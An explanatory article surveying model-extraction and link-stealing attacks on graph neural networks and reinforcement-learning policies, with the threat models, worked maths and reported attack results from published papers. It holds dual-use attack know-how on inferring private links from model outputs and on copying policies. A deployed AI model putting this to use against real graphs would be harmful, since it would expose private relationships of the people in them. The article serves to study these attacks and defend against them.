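# Stealing links and knowledge from graph neural networks and reinforcement-learning policies through their outputs

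## What are graph neural networks, reinforcement-learning policies and extraction attacks?

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker queries a machine-learning model and trains a copy on its answers. Link stealing targets the data behind a graph neural network (GNN), a model that computes over networks of people, documents or molecules. The attacker uses the GNN's outputs to infer which members of the network are connected. Both attacks can work with black-box access, meaning the attacker sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its parameters. The model under attack is called the target model, and the attacker's copy is called the surrogate.

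*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates link stealing with a hypothetical social network that uses an outside company's tool to train a fake-account detector on its users and their friendships. To debug the detector, the social network sends the company the results for some users, which give the probability that each account is fake and the probability that it is genuine. Researchers call such a list of class probabilities a posterior. The social network doesn't share the friendships, but friends tend to have similar posteriors, so the company can guess which users are friends. The paper's experiments used eight real-world datasets, not a working detector.

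A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) copied a policy that kept a pole upright on a moving cart in a simulator. They recorded the states and the policy's pushes to the left or right, but not the probabilities behind those pushes, and trained a surrogate that earned the same reward as the original.

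### Model extraction

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the extraction attack in its present form. By then, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML had begun to let customers upload data, train a model on it and get predictions over the internet, and some services let a model's owner charge other users per query. An attacker sends inputs to such a service, records the outputs and fits a model to the input-output pairs.

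For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the fitting is ordinary algebra. Given an input x of d numbers, the model returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Every query therefore yields one linear equation, and d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. Against Amazon's service Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model trained on images of digits. A decision tree for credit data on BigML took 1,150 queries. Each copy matched its target on every input they tested, though the "victims" were models that they had trained in their own accounts. They also tried the obvious defence, which is to return only the winning label. The attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of the input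 space for several kinds of model, at a cost of up to 100 times as many queries.

Deep networks rarely allow such exact solutions, so attackers mostly train a surrogate model, using the target's answers as labels. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps essentially the 2016 definition and lists language models, image generators and reinforcement-learning agents among the systems that researchers have attacked since.

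Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to build it or paying for each query. Someone on reconnaissance wants a copy they can inspect to prepare a further attack on the original. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used copies in this second way against pole-balancing policies. They trained surrogates on 1,000 to 5,000 observations and searched each surrogate for tiny input changes that would alter its action. For one target, the changes found with 5,000 observations also altered the original's action about 175 times in a 500-step run, compared with about 3 times with 1,000 observations. Their attacker saw the rewards as well as the actions and had its own copy of the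 simulator.

Copying a model and inferring its private data are different attacks. An attacker can build a perfect surrogate without learning anything about individual training records, or map a friendship network without training a surrogate. But some classifiers store training examples as part of the model, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered significant information about individual examples by extracting one.

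A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy or by its fidelity to the target. Jagielski and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the surrogate's label for an input matches the true label, and fidelity, in the version they measure, as the probability that it matches the target's label. Suppose the target labels 90 out of 100 inputs correctly. A surrogate that repeats all the target's answers, including its mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while one that labels every input correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A thief will usually prefer the second surrogate. The first is more useful for reconnaissance, because an attack rehearsed on it is more likely to work on the target.

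Fidelity also depends on which inputs it is averaged over. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other. The strictest goal for an attacker with black-box access is functional equivalence, which means agreement on all possible inputs. Even then, the attacker cannot determine the exact weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Training alone also tends to fall short of full agreement. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the target's training data and settings, yet the best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%. The paper attributes this to randomness in the training of both models.

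### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and links, also called edges, between some pairs of nodes. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it. In Citeseer, a standard test graph, the nodes are 3,327 documents and the links are 4,732 citations between them. A document's features record which words it contains from a vocabulary of 3,703. The task is to sort the documents into six classes, given labels for only 20 documents per class.

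For computation, a graph of n nodes becomes an adjacency matrix A, a table with n rows and n columns. The entry A_uv is 1 if nodes u and v share a link and 0 if they do not. The features form a second matrix, X, with one row per node. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, combined the two in a layer that most of the attack literature takes as its model case:

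H⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ᵏ⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here H⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the numbers that describe each node after k layers, one row per node, and H⁽⁰⁾ is simply X. W⁽ᵏ⁾ is a matrix of weights, which training adjusts and which all nodes share. The symbol σ stands for a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments:

Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

Adding the identity matrix I gives every node a link to itself, so that its own features stay in the sum. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node u, d_u, is the number of u's neighbours plus one. Â_uv equals 1/√(d_u d_v) if u and v share a link or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, and the weights keep nodes with many links from producing ever larger sums. After the last layer, the softmax function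 turns each node's row into probabilities that add up to 1, called the node's posterior.

A graph of three people shows what this does to private links. Ana has the feature 1, while Ben and Cleo both have the feature 0. Ana and Ben are friends, and Cleo has no friends in the graph. For Ana and Ben, d is 2, so every weight between and within the pair is 1/2. Multiplying by Â gives each of them ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5, while Cleo keeps her 0. Ana and Ben now have the same value despite their different features, and Ben no longer matches Cleo. The learned weights and σ give equal rows equal outputs, so Ana and Ben will have the same posteriors however the network is trained. In a real graph both would have other friends, so their sums would overlap only in part and their posteriors would be similar instead of identical.

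A second layer mixes the already mixed rows again, so each node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. With k layers, a node's output depends on the features of nodes up to k links away. This mixing helps the network classify Citeseer's documents from 120 labels, so an owner cannot remove it without losing much of the reason for using a GNN. Similar posteriors do not prove a link, because two papers on one subject can have similar words and similar posteriors without either citing the other. Kipf and Welling also point out that linked nodes need not be similar.

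The queries an outsider can make depend on how the owner uses the GNN. In the transductive setting, the GNN makes predictions only about the graph it was trained on. The system already holds all the features and links, so a query in the attacks of He and colleagues contains only a node's identifier. In the inductive setting, the GNN also makes predictions about new nodes or entire new graphs, and a query has to include features and sometimes links.

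In *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) built GraphSAGE for the inductive case, giving new Reddit posts and protein networks from other organisms as examples. GraphSAGE learns a general rule for combining a node's row of numbers with those of its neighbours. For each node, it draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, condenses their rows into one (by averaging them, for instance), joins the result to the node's own row and passes both through a layer of weights. None of these steps requires the node to have been in the training graph. Kipf and Welling introduced their graph convolutional network for transductive use, but *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that it can also be used in inductive settings.

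### Policies and their environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error in an environment, the world or simulator that responds to its actions. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones

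"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page documents a small example, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Chen and colleagues used this task, as did Behzadan and Hsu. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Every step earns a reward of 1. A run, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

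A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, or simply names one action. A sensible policy for the cart pushes left when the pole is falling left, which brings the cart back under the pole. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Training usually maximises the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, whereas evaluations of a trained policy often report the undiscounted return. A policy that drops the pole after 60 steps has an undiscounted return of 60, and the best possible is 500. An attacker who watches the policy collects pairs of states and actions, and can train a surrogate on them by imitation learning, which means learning to act from examples of another agent's behaviour.

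### How researchers score the attacks

A link-stealing attack scores each pair of nodes, for instance by how close their posteriors are, and predicts a link if the score passes a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the attack finds. If a graph has 200 links and an attack predicts 50, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%.

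Both figures change with the threshold, so He and colleagues mainly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of real links that the attack finds against the share of unlinked pairs that it wrongly labels as linked, as the threshold loosens. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare links are. Citeseer has 4,732 links among about 5.5 million possible pairs, roughly one in 1,170, so an attack can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the pairs it labels as linked.

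Researchers evaluate surrogates by fidelity and, for policies, also by the return ratio, which is the surrogate's average total reward divided by the target policy's. The return ratio serves the same purpose as accuracy does for classifiers. A surrogate that balances the pole for 500 steps has a ratio of 1 against a target that does the same, even if it often pushes left where the target pushes right. The ratio makes sense only when the target's average total reward is positive, which isn't true in every environment.

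The simplest measure of a copied policy's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Chen and colleagues instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the two policies' probability distributions over actions, so their fidelity figures do not measure how often the policies choose the same action.

### How these targets differ from image classifiers

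Much of the research on model extraction concerns image classifiers, which process each picture independently of the others. By contrast, a GNN's answer about Ben depends partly on Ana's features. This dependence makes link stealing possible. It also makes the model harder to copy, because an attacker who does not know a node's neighbours does not know the whole input behind the answer.

A policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change which picture it sees next. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its target policy in 99% of the states that the target visits. One wrong push can tilt the pole further than the target ever let it tilt, into a state for which the surrogate has no examples, where a second mistake is more likely. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity on recorded states and still earn a poor return.

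An attacker also knows that a valid picture is a grid of pixels, each within a known range of brightness. A control policy instead takes sensor readings, and Zhuang (2025) stresses in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* that an outsider may not know what the readings mean or what scale they use. Even the documented pole-balancing task has this difficulty. Gymnasium's documentation lists cart positions up to 4.8 units and pole angles up to 24 degrees in either direction, but an episode ends at half of each. If an attacker drew both values evenly from the listed ranges, three-quarters of the queries would fall outside the limits at which an episode ends. The documentation gives no bounds for the two velocities.

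## What can each attacker see, ask and already know?

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The threat model for an image classifier sold as a cloud service is simple, because any customer can send complete, valid pictures and record the answers. Attacks on GNNs and policies need more assumptions, because the attacker often lacks part of the input, such as a node's links or a robot's sensor readings. Two papers can both assume black-box access and still give their attackers very different powers.

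### Attackers who want a graph's links

In the fake-account example of He and colleagues, the attacker is the company that supplied the training tool. They also mention departments of one organisation that share a GNN's predictions. Both arrangements are ordinary, but the supplier needs the attack only if the social network runs the tool on its own machines, because a supplier that hosted the training would already have the friendship data. A fake-account detector also reveals less than a model with many classes. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so each user's posterior is effectively a single number, and many strangers will have nearly the same one. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) gives another motive for collecting posteriors, which is to map a computer network before a cyberattack. That attacker would first need access to predictions about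 the network's machines.

In *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021), Alice holds the links and Bob holds the features. Bob sends Alice features and labels, Alice trains a GNN on them together with her links, and Bob then queries it about other users. To find links, he alters one user's features and checks whose predictions change. The setup follows a real plan at an unnamed international internet company, where one division records how users interact and another records what they do. Privacy concerns stop the first division from giving its data to the second. Wu, Long and colleagues add that Facebook's advertising department would need predictions from the department that holds the social network.

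This is the best-supported of the GNN scenarios, although outsiders cannot check an unnamed example. The paper's comparison with commercial platforms such as Google's Vertex AI is weaker because, by the paper's own description, users supply those platforms' training data. The platforms would therefore have no secret links of their own for an attacker to steal.

In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) consider two of Bob's advantages unrealistic. Alice looks up the complete neighbourhood for every query, and Bob may ask about the same users many times. Their attacker asks about each node only once and must build each query from what they already know. A query contains a node's features and either no links, the links to its neighbours, or all links up to two steps away. The attacker also has a shadow dataset, a separate graph on which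 to train a stand-in for the target and practise the attack.

Wu, He and colleagues suggest that the attacker could collect features by crawling social media. This requires no insider, but the attacker must know who was in the training graph and convert their profiles into numbers the same way the owner did. The versions of the attack that use links are less plausible, because they assume the attacker knows the links around two people but not whether those two are linked. The version without links is more plausible, but the attacker's prior knowledge can matter more in it than the target's answers. On Pubmed, a citation graph, an attack that used only the features and never queried the target had an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.768 for posteriors alone. On DBLP, another citation graph, posteriors did better, with 0.781 against 0.692 for features.

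*GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2023) places the attacker inside a graph that keeps changing. In the paper's example, a healthcare provider wants to know which other providers one of its patients sees. It cannot query the model about the people or organisations it is investigating, so it introduces a new patient, books an appointment with another provider and studies the predictions for the nodes it controls. In *Node injection link stealing attack* (Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2024), the attacker also attaches new nodes to a target in a changing graph. *GRID* (2025) describes a related method in which the attacker attaches one new node to each of two people and checks how much the second new node changes the prediction for the first.

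Fake accounts are easy to create on a professional network such as LinkedIn, where Song, Kabir and Mehnaz imagine an attacker posing as a fellow graduate. The attack also requires the service to show users the class probabilities for their own accounts, which is doubtful. The paper cites Amazon and LinkedIn as companies that use inductive GNNs, but their users can't necessarily read the raw outputs. A fake patient is harder to create than a fake profile, and the attacker may have to wait a week for the owner to update the graph.

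### Attackers who want a policy

Behzadan and Hsu assume an attacker who watches a policy without interfering and also has the rewards and a copy of the simulator. They don't name a specific deployment. A passer-by watching a delivery robot would have much less information, because they would see the robot turn but not the sensor readings that made it turn or the reward its designers chose.

In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker operates the agent. A customer could place a robot in chosen surroundings, or start a game-playing program in different situations, and record what it does. This is plausible for a game, because the owner of a copy can run it as often as they like and can often read the state from the screen. Chen and colleagues also cite the driving companies Wayve and Mobileye as evidence that such policies have commercial value. Copying a car's policy this way would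 be much harder, because the buyer would have to record what the sensors feed into the policy as well as how the car moves.

*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) assumes the attacker has no access to the environment. The attacker sends a controller lists of numbers, without knowing their meaning or scale, and receives actions. The paper proposes two situations where this could apply: the attacker reaches someone else's controller over a network, or could use the real equipment but wants to avoid the cost, the damage or the risk of detection. Its examples of reinforcement learning in control systems include DeepMind's work on cooling and a throttle valve in a combustion engine. These examples show that such policies exist, but not that strangers can query them.

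A controller normally reads its own sensors. An intruder who can replace those readings can already make the equipment misbehave, so they have less need to copy the policy. The scenario is more plausible if the policy runs as a remote service that accepts readings from many customers.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, study an attacker who can query a trained navigation policy and tries to recover the floor plan of the building it was trained in. In another version, the attacker tries to pick the right robot configuration from a list. They deliberately assume a powerful attacker who knows the possible states and actions, the starting conditions and the reward function. The threat is most plausible for a robot trained in one private building, because its policy can memorise that building's map. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work well in many environments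 may leak less.

None of these papers reports a real case of someone stealing links from a GNN or of an outsider copying a control policy. They mention deployments only as motivation, and their experiments use research datasets and simulators. Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a real-world example of the danger of extracted models, but that case involved neither graphs nor control policies.

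### The threat models side by side

| Setting | What is secret | What the attacker may query | What comes back | What the attacker knows beforehand | What counts as success | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier as a paid service (Zhao and colleagues) | The model | Any picture | Class probabilities or a label | The range of pixel values, often similar pictures | A copy with high accuracy or fidelity | Price per query, query caps, monitoring |
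| Posterior by node identifier (He and colleagues) | Links in the training graph | Any node in that graph | Its posterior | Any combination of node features, some links and a shadow dataset, or none of them | Telling linked pairs from unlinked ones | Access to the predictions, choice of threshold |
| Features sent to a partner who holds the links (Wu, Long and colleagues) | Links among the queried nodes | The same nodes repeatedly, with altered features | Class probabilities | Node features, a guess at the share of pairs with links | Finding many links with few false ones | Need for repeated queries, which the partner could notice |
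| Attacker's own subgraph (Wu, He and colleagues) | Links in the training graph | Each node once, with any links the attacker knows | Its posterior | Node features, a shadow dataset, sometimes nearby links | Telling linked pairs from unlinked ones | Need for features in the model's format |
| Node added to a live graph (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz) | Links of nodes that the attacker cannot query | The attacker's own nodes | Their class probabilities | Features of those nodes, sometimes the target's number of links | Naming the target's neighbours | Update schedule, changes made by other users |
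| Watching normal operation (Behzadan and Hsu) | The policy | Nothing | States, actions and rewards | A replica of the environment | Attacks built on the copy also work on the target | Number of observations |
| Running the agent in a simulator or other normal environment (Chen and colleagues) | The policy | States that the agent reaches as it runs | Actions, without probabilities | The environment, but not the training algorithm | Similar reward and similar actions | Time and cost of running the agent |
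| Networked controller without its environment (Zhuang and colleagues) | The policy | Any list of numbers of the right length | Actions | Neither the meaning nor the range of the inputs | Similar reward in the real environment | Query budget, inputs far from real states |
| Published policy (Pan and colleagues) | The training environment | Any state | Actions | Possible states and actions, starting conditions, reward function | Recovering the map or picking the right candidate | Several environments can explain the same policy |

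### Query limits and label-only answers

Owners rarely allow as many queries as researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. When asked how many queries outsiders could make, 36.5% answered none, about 15.5% fewer than 100, and about 15.5% an unlimited number. Only 13.3% gave a range between 100 and unlimited, and the rest did not answer. Of 40 published model-stealing attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers, 35 needed at least 100 queries. About 10% of the systems let outsiders see outputs without submitting inputs. This resembles watching a policy at work, and few model-stealing papers have studied it. The respondents came from personal contacts, social media and online AI communities and worked on many kinds of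 AI, so the percentages may not hold for GNNs or controllers.

Researchers have since tried smaller budgets. The attack in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) builds most of the surrogate before sending any queries. *Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) allows its attacker 5% of the nodes in the training graph, the links among those nodes, and one label per node. This is between 135 and 1,724 nodes on the paper's four test graphs, still more than the owners who set a limit below 100 would allow. The paper gives three hypothetical uses for the attack: a competitor copying a commercial GNN, an attacker preparing further attacks, and an auditor checking a model for weaknesses or infringement.

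Song, Jia and Palanisamy also found that the public code for most earlier GNN-copying attacks gives the target model the full graph when it answers queries, even where the papers describe a more restricted attacker. Those results therefore apply to an attacker who gets better answers than the stated threat model allows.

Query limits are much less effective against link stealing than against model theft. In the attacks that compare posteriors, two queries can test one suspected friendship, and *n* queries cover *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 99 queries, an attacker can score 4,851 pairs. A cap low enough to thwart most model thieves can therefore leave many private links exposed. The cap is more effective against Bob, who has to keep repeating his queries.

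Owners can also return only the winning label. When Wu, He and colleagues tried this, their attacks lost at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and changed little on the other four graphs. The highest probability in each posterior was usually so dominant that the label carried almost the same information. Linked nodes also often share a class, but a shared label is weak evidence that a particular pair is linked. If Citeseer's six classes were equal in size, about 920,000 pairs of documents would share a class, almost 200 times the number of links. Returning only labels should hinder Bob more, because he can't see a small change in a probability unless it changes the winning class.

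A policy's owner has no similar option, because the agent has to act. In Zhuang and colleagues' setting, each action consists of numbers between −1 and 1, which can give a copier more information than a choice between left and right.

### Who bears the harm

Copying a model mainly harms its owner, who paid for the data, training and testing. Stolen links can harm the owner too. In an example from He and colleagues, each link in a chemical network required expensive experiments. *Graph in the Vault* (2025) describes a recommender system that runs on users' devices. The products' prices and categories are public, but the vendor has learned the relationships between products from customer behaviour and wants to keep them secret.

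Stealing links from a social or medical graph harms people who did not build the model. Song, Kabir and Mehnaz note that a patient's links to providers and support groups can reveal the patient's condition, and that exposing them may violate HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Only the model's owner, not the patient, can cap the queries, shorten the answers or inspect the logs, and the owner also bears the loss if these measures make the service less useful. In the Alice and Bob arrangement, both parties can belong to the same company, while the people at risk are its users. A link also involves two people, and one person's consent to share it does not cover the other.

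Policy attacks can also harm people other than the policy's owner. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a copied controller could help an attacker damage equipment or its surroundings, which would put anyone working nearby at risk. If a navigation policy reveals a floor plan, the people who live or work in the building lose privacy, even if they have no connection to the company that trained the robot.

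## How do similar predictions reveal that two nodes are linked?

The simplest attack on a GNN's private links measures the distance between two nodes' posteriors, the class probabilities the GNN outputs for each node. Linked nodes have closer posteriors on average because a graph convolution mixes their features, but unlinked nodes can have close posteriors too.

### A link and a false alarm

Suppose paper P has the features (1, 0), paper Q has the features (0, 1), and their only link is the citation between them. As with Ana and Ben in the first section, every weight in Â is 1/2, so one graph convolution turns both papers' features into (0.5, 0.5) and the two papers get identical outputs.

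A network that uses only the features can distinguish P from Q. If its weights double each feature value before the softmax, P's posterior is (0.88, 0.12) and Q's is (0.12, 0.88). The Euclidean distance between these posteriors is 1.08. With the same weights, the graph convolution gives both papers the posterior (0.5, 0.5), so the distance is 0.

Now take two papers, R and S, that have no links but share the features (1, 0). With no neighbors to average in, the graph convolution leaves their features unchanged. Both get the posterior (0.88, 0.12), so the distance between their posteriors is again 0. An attacker who relies on distance alone will wrongly infer that R and S are linked.

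An attacker who also has the features-only network can avoid this mistake by comparing distances with and without the graph. The graph reduced the distance between P and Q from 1.08 to 0, whereas the distance between R and S was already 0 without it. But this comparison fails when two linked papers have the same features, because their distance is 0 with or without the graph.

Chen, Ma and Zheng (2024) point out in *DM4Steal* that unlinked nodes with a common neighbour also cause false alarms. Suppose papers T and U are each linked only to paper M, and M has no other links. M's features then enter the sums for both T and U with a weight of 1/√6 (about 0.41), compared with 0.5 for each paper's own features, so much of what the network computes for T and U is the same.

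These examples make it hard to interpret a high attack score. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (2024) notes that similarity attacks work remarkably well on sparse graphs whose linked nodes have similar features. Some of their success may come from the features rather than from the GNN's processing of the links.

### Eight attacks from three kinds of knowledge

He et al. considered three things an attacker might have besides the posteriors: the nodes' features, part of the private graph, and a shadow dataset. The attacker may have any combination of the three, or none, so there are eight attacks.

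An attacker with none of them can only compare posteriors. Of the eight distance measures that He and colleagues tried, correlation distance worked best:

d(p, q) = 1 − (p − p̄)·(q − q̄) / (‖p − p̄‖ ‖q − q̄‖)

Here p and q are two posteriors, and p̄ and q̄ are the averages of their entries. The measure compares the pattern of the probabilities, regardless of how confident the network is. For example, the posteriors (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have a correlation distance of 0 because both give the first class the highest probability and split the rest evenly. On Citeseer, correlation distance gave an AUC of 0.959, while cosine distance, which doesn't subtract the averages, gave 0.946.

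Canberra distance performed worst, at 0.801. It divides each difference by the sum of the two entries, so the gap between 0.001 and 0.003 counts as much as the gap between 0.2 and 0.6. Tiny probabilities for irrelevant classes can therefore outweigh the informative ones.

Correlation distance would be a poor choice against the fake-account detector from the first section. With only two classes, the distance is 0 if both posteriors favour the same class and 2 if they favour different ones, so it depends only on whether the predicted labels match. All eight graphs in the experiments had at least three classes, so this problem did not arise there.

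If the attacker has the features and a few labels, they can train a reference model, a network that takes only features as input. For each pair of nodes, they can then measure the distance between the features, the distance between the target's posteriors, the distance between the reference model's posteriors, and the target's distance minus the reference model's. This last measure separated P and Q from R and S.

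Part of the private graph gives the attacker examples of linked pairs, and with these they can train a classifier instead of picking one distance. He and colleagues gave it all eight distances, plus numbers based on each posterior's entropy:

e(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy measures how unsure the network is. It is 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.37 for (0.88, 0.12). The order of the two nodes should not matter, so the attack combines their entropies in four symmetric ways: the average, product, absolute difference and squared difference. It combines the posteriors in the same four ways, class by class. On Citeseer, with six classes, the classifier gets 8 + 4 + 24 = 36 numbers per pair.

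With a shadow dataset, the attacker trains the classifier on the stand-in GNN's posteriors and then applies it to the target GNN's posteriors. The shadow and target graphs usually have different numbers of classes, so the classifier uses only the eight distances and four entropy numbers, not the class-by-class values. The remaining attacks combine these methods, and those that use node features also use the reference model's outputs.

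### Which knowledge helped most

He and colleagues ran the attacks on three citation graphs and five chemical ones, ranging from 2,708 to 43,471 nodes. The target was a two-layer graph convolutional network trained on the labels of a random 10% of the nodes. For each graph, they collected all the linked pairs and an equal number of random unlinked pairs, then tested the attacks on half of these pairs. The other half served as the "part of the graph" that some attackers know, so those attackers had half of all the links, although varying the amount of training data made little difference.

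The table gives the AUC on Citeseer, the AUC on ENZYMES, the chemical graph that was hardest to attack, and the simple average over all eight graphs. Rows with a shadow dataset report the result for each target using the best of the seven shadow datasets available.

| Knowledge besides posteriors | Citeseer | ENZYMES | Average of eight graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correlation distance) | 0.959 | 0.635 | 0.82 |
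| Shadow dataset | 0.965 | 0.747 | 0.84 |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 | 0.882 | 0.94 |
| Part of the graph and shadow dataset | 0.967 | 0.741 | 0.86 |
| Features and shadow dataset | 0.969 | 0.685 | 0.92 |
| Features and part of the graph | 0.981 | 0.891 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 | 0.94 |

Knowing part of the target's graph helped the attack most. On its own, it raised the average score from 0.82 to 0.94, with every graph scoring between 0.882 and 0.973. Features helped second most, and the shadow dataset helped least. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) lists the need for an auxiliary graph as a limitation of the strongest variants. In these results, the most useful one was part of the target's own graph, which is also the hardest to get.

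The attack worked less well when the attacker used a shadow dataset along with part of the graph, because the classifier could no longer use the class-by-class numbers. Those were its most useful inputs, probably because they show which classes the two nodes belong to as well as how similar they are.

The results in the shadow-dataset rows are also better than a real attacker should expect, since the attacker would not know in advance which dataset works best. Datasets from the same field usually transferred better, but not always. Against ENZYMES, the chemical graph DHFR gave an AUC of 0.514, close to guessing. Against Citeseer, the chemical graph AIDS gave 0.801, far below the 0.959 the attacker could get without a shadow dataset.

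An attacker whose only background knowledge is the nodes' features would have done better to ignore the target's answers on six of the eight graphs. On all five chemical graphs and one citation graph, the distance between the features worked better than any of the three measures that used a trained model. The target's posteriors were best on the other two citation graphs. The subtraction that worked for P and Q was not the best choice on any graph.

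Posteriors helped even attackers who already knew part of the graph. He and colleagues trained a conventional link predictor on three features of each pair of nodes: the number of neighbours they share, that number as a fraction of their combined neighbours, and the product of their neighbour counts. Most of the attacks outperformed this predictor. On the chemical graph COX2, all eight did, the best by more than 20%.

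The distance between posteriors separates broad groups of pairs better than it identifies individual links. For Pubmed, He and colleagues calculated the AUC for the closest half of the pairs within narrow bands of correlation distance. The AUC was 0.608 for distances up to 0.01, 0.535 for the next band, and about 0.40 for the two after that. Pubmed's overall AUC of 0.874 must therefore come mainly from distinguishing close pairs from distant ones.

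An attacker without example links must also choose a threshold. He et al. split the distances into two clusters and labelled the pairs in the cluster with smaller distances as linked. On Citeseer this found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%. On ENZYMES it found all of them, but its precision was 50.1%, about the same as labelling every pair as linked. Both precision figures depend on half the test pairs being linked, whereas the proportion in a real graph is far smaller.

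The attacks worked on more than one kind of GNN. When the attacker had node features and part of the graph, the AUC on COX2 was 0.987 against the graph convolutional network, 0.982 against GraphSAGE and 0.984 against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. ENZYMES was again an exception: the AUC fell from 0.891 against the graph convolutional network to 0.747 against GraphSAGE and 0.766 against the graph attention network.

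### When the query leaves out the link

A transductive GNN averages over the private link every time it makes a prediction, but the attacker that Wu, He and colleagues studied has to build each query and can't include the link they are looking for. If a query contains no links, the network averages each node only with itself. P and Q would then get (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), without the averaging that revealed their link.

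Two sources of information about the links remain. Linked nodes may have similar features, and the trained network may reveal that similarity better than a simple distance between the features. The private links also influenced the network's weights during training, so the weights may still contain some information about them.

Wu, He and colleagues tested ten attacks on three citation graphs, two graphs of products bought together on Amazon, and a graph of mutual followers on the music service LastFM. They used half of each graph's nodes for the target and the other half for the attacker's shadow dataset. Three attacks used only posteriors, and the other seven added features, facts about the nodes' neighbourhoods, or both. For comparison, they trained link predictors that never queried the target.

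When the attacker had node features but no links, adding the target's posteriors raised the AUC on every graph. The gain ranged from 0.013 on Pubmed to 0.142 on DBLP and averaged about 0.08 over the six graphs. This gain measures leakage from the target better than the full attack's AUC does, because it excludes what the attacker could have inferred from the features alone.

Knowing the nodes' other neighbours helped the attacker. With that knowledge, the best attack that used posteriors beat the best predictor that didn't by an average of 6.5 AUC points, ranging from 2.4 on the Amazon computer-products graph to 12.5 on DBLP. On the same Amazon graph, though, attacks that used only posteriors reached an AUC of at most 0.845, while a predictor that used only facts about neighbourhoods, such as the number of shared neighbours, reached 0.932. Supplying links up to two steps away instead of one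 raised the AUC of the posterior-only attack by just 0.15 points on average.

The attack still worked when the shadow dataset was quite different from the target's data. Against the Cora citation graph, the AUC stayed between 0.847 and 0.867 no matter which of the six graphs the shadow data came from. Against Pubmed, it varied more, from 0.737 to 0.814. Using a shadow dataset with a tenth of the nodes lowered the AUC by at most about 6 points on five of the graphs but by 14 on LastFM, where the smaller sample kept less than 3% of the links. On dense graphs, the design of the attacker's stand-in model also mattered. On the Amazon photo-products graph, the AUC without any links in the query fell from 0.877 to 0.722 when the stand-in used a different GNN design from the target's.

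Wu, He and colleagues also looked for "surprising" links, meaning those that their attack detected but a conventional predictor missed. On all six graphs, these were more common among the tenth of linked pairs with the least similar features than among linked pairs as a whole. This matters for privacy because a friendship between two people with nothing obvious in common is hard to guess from their profiles.

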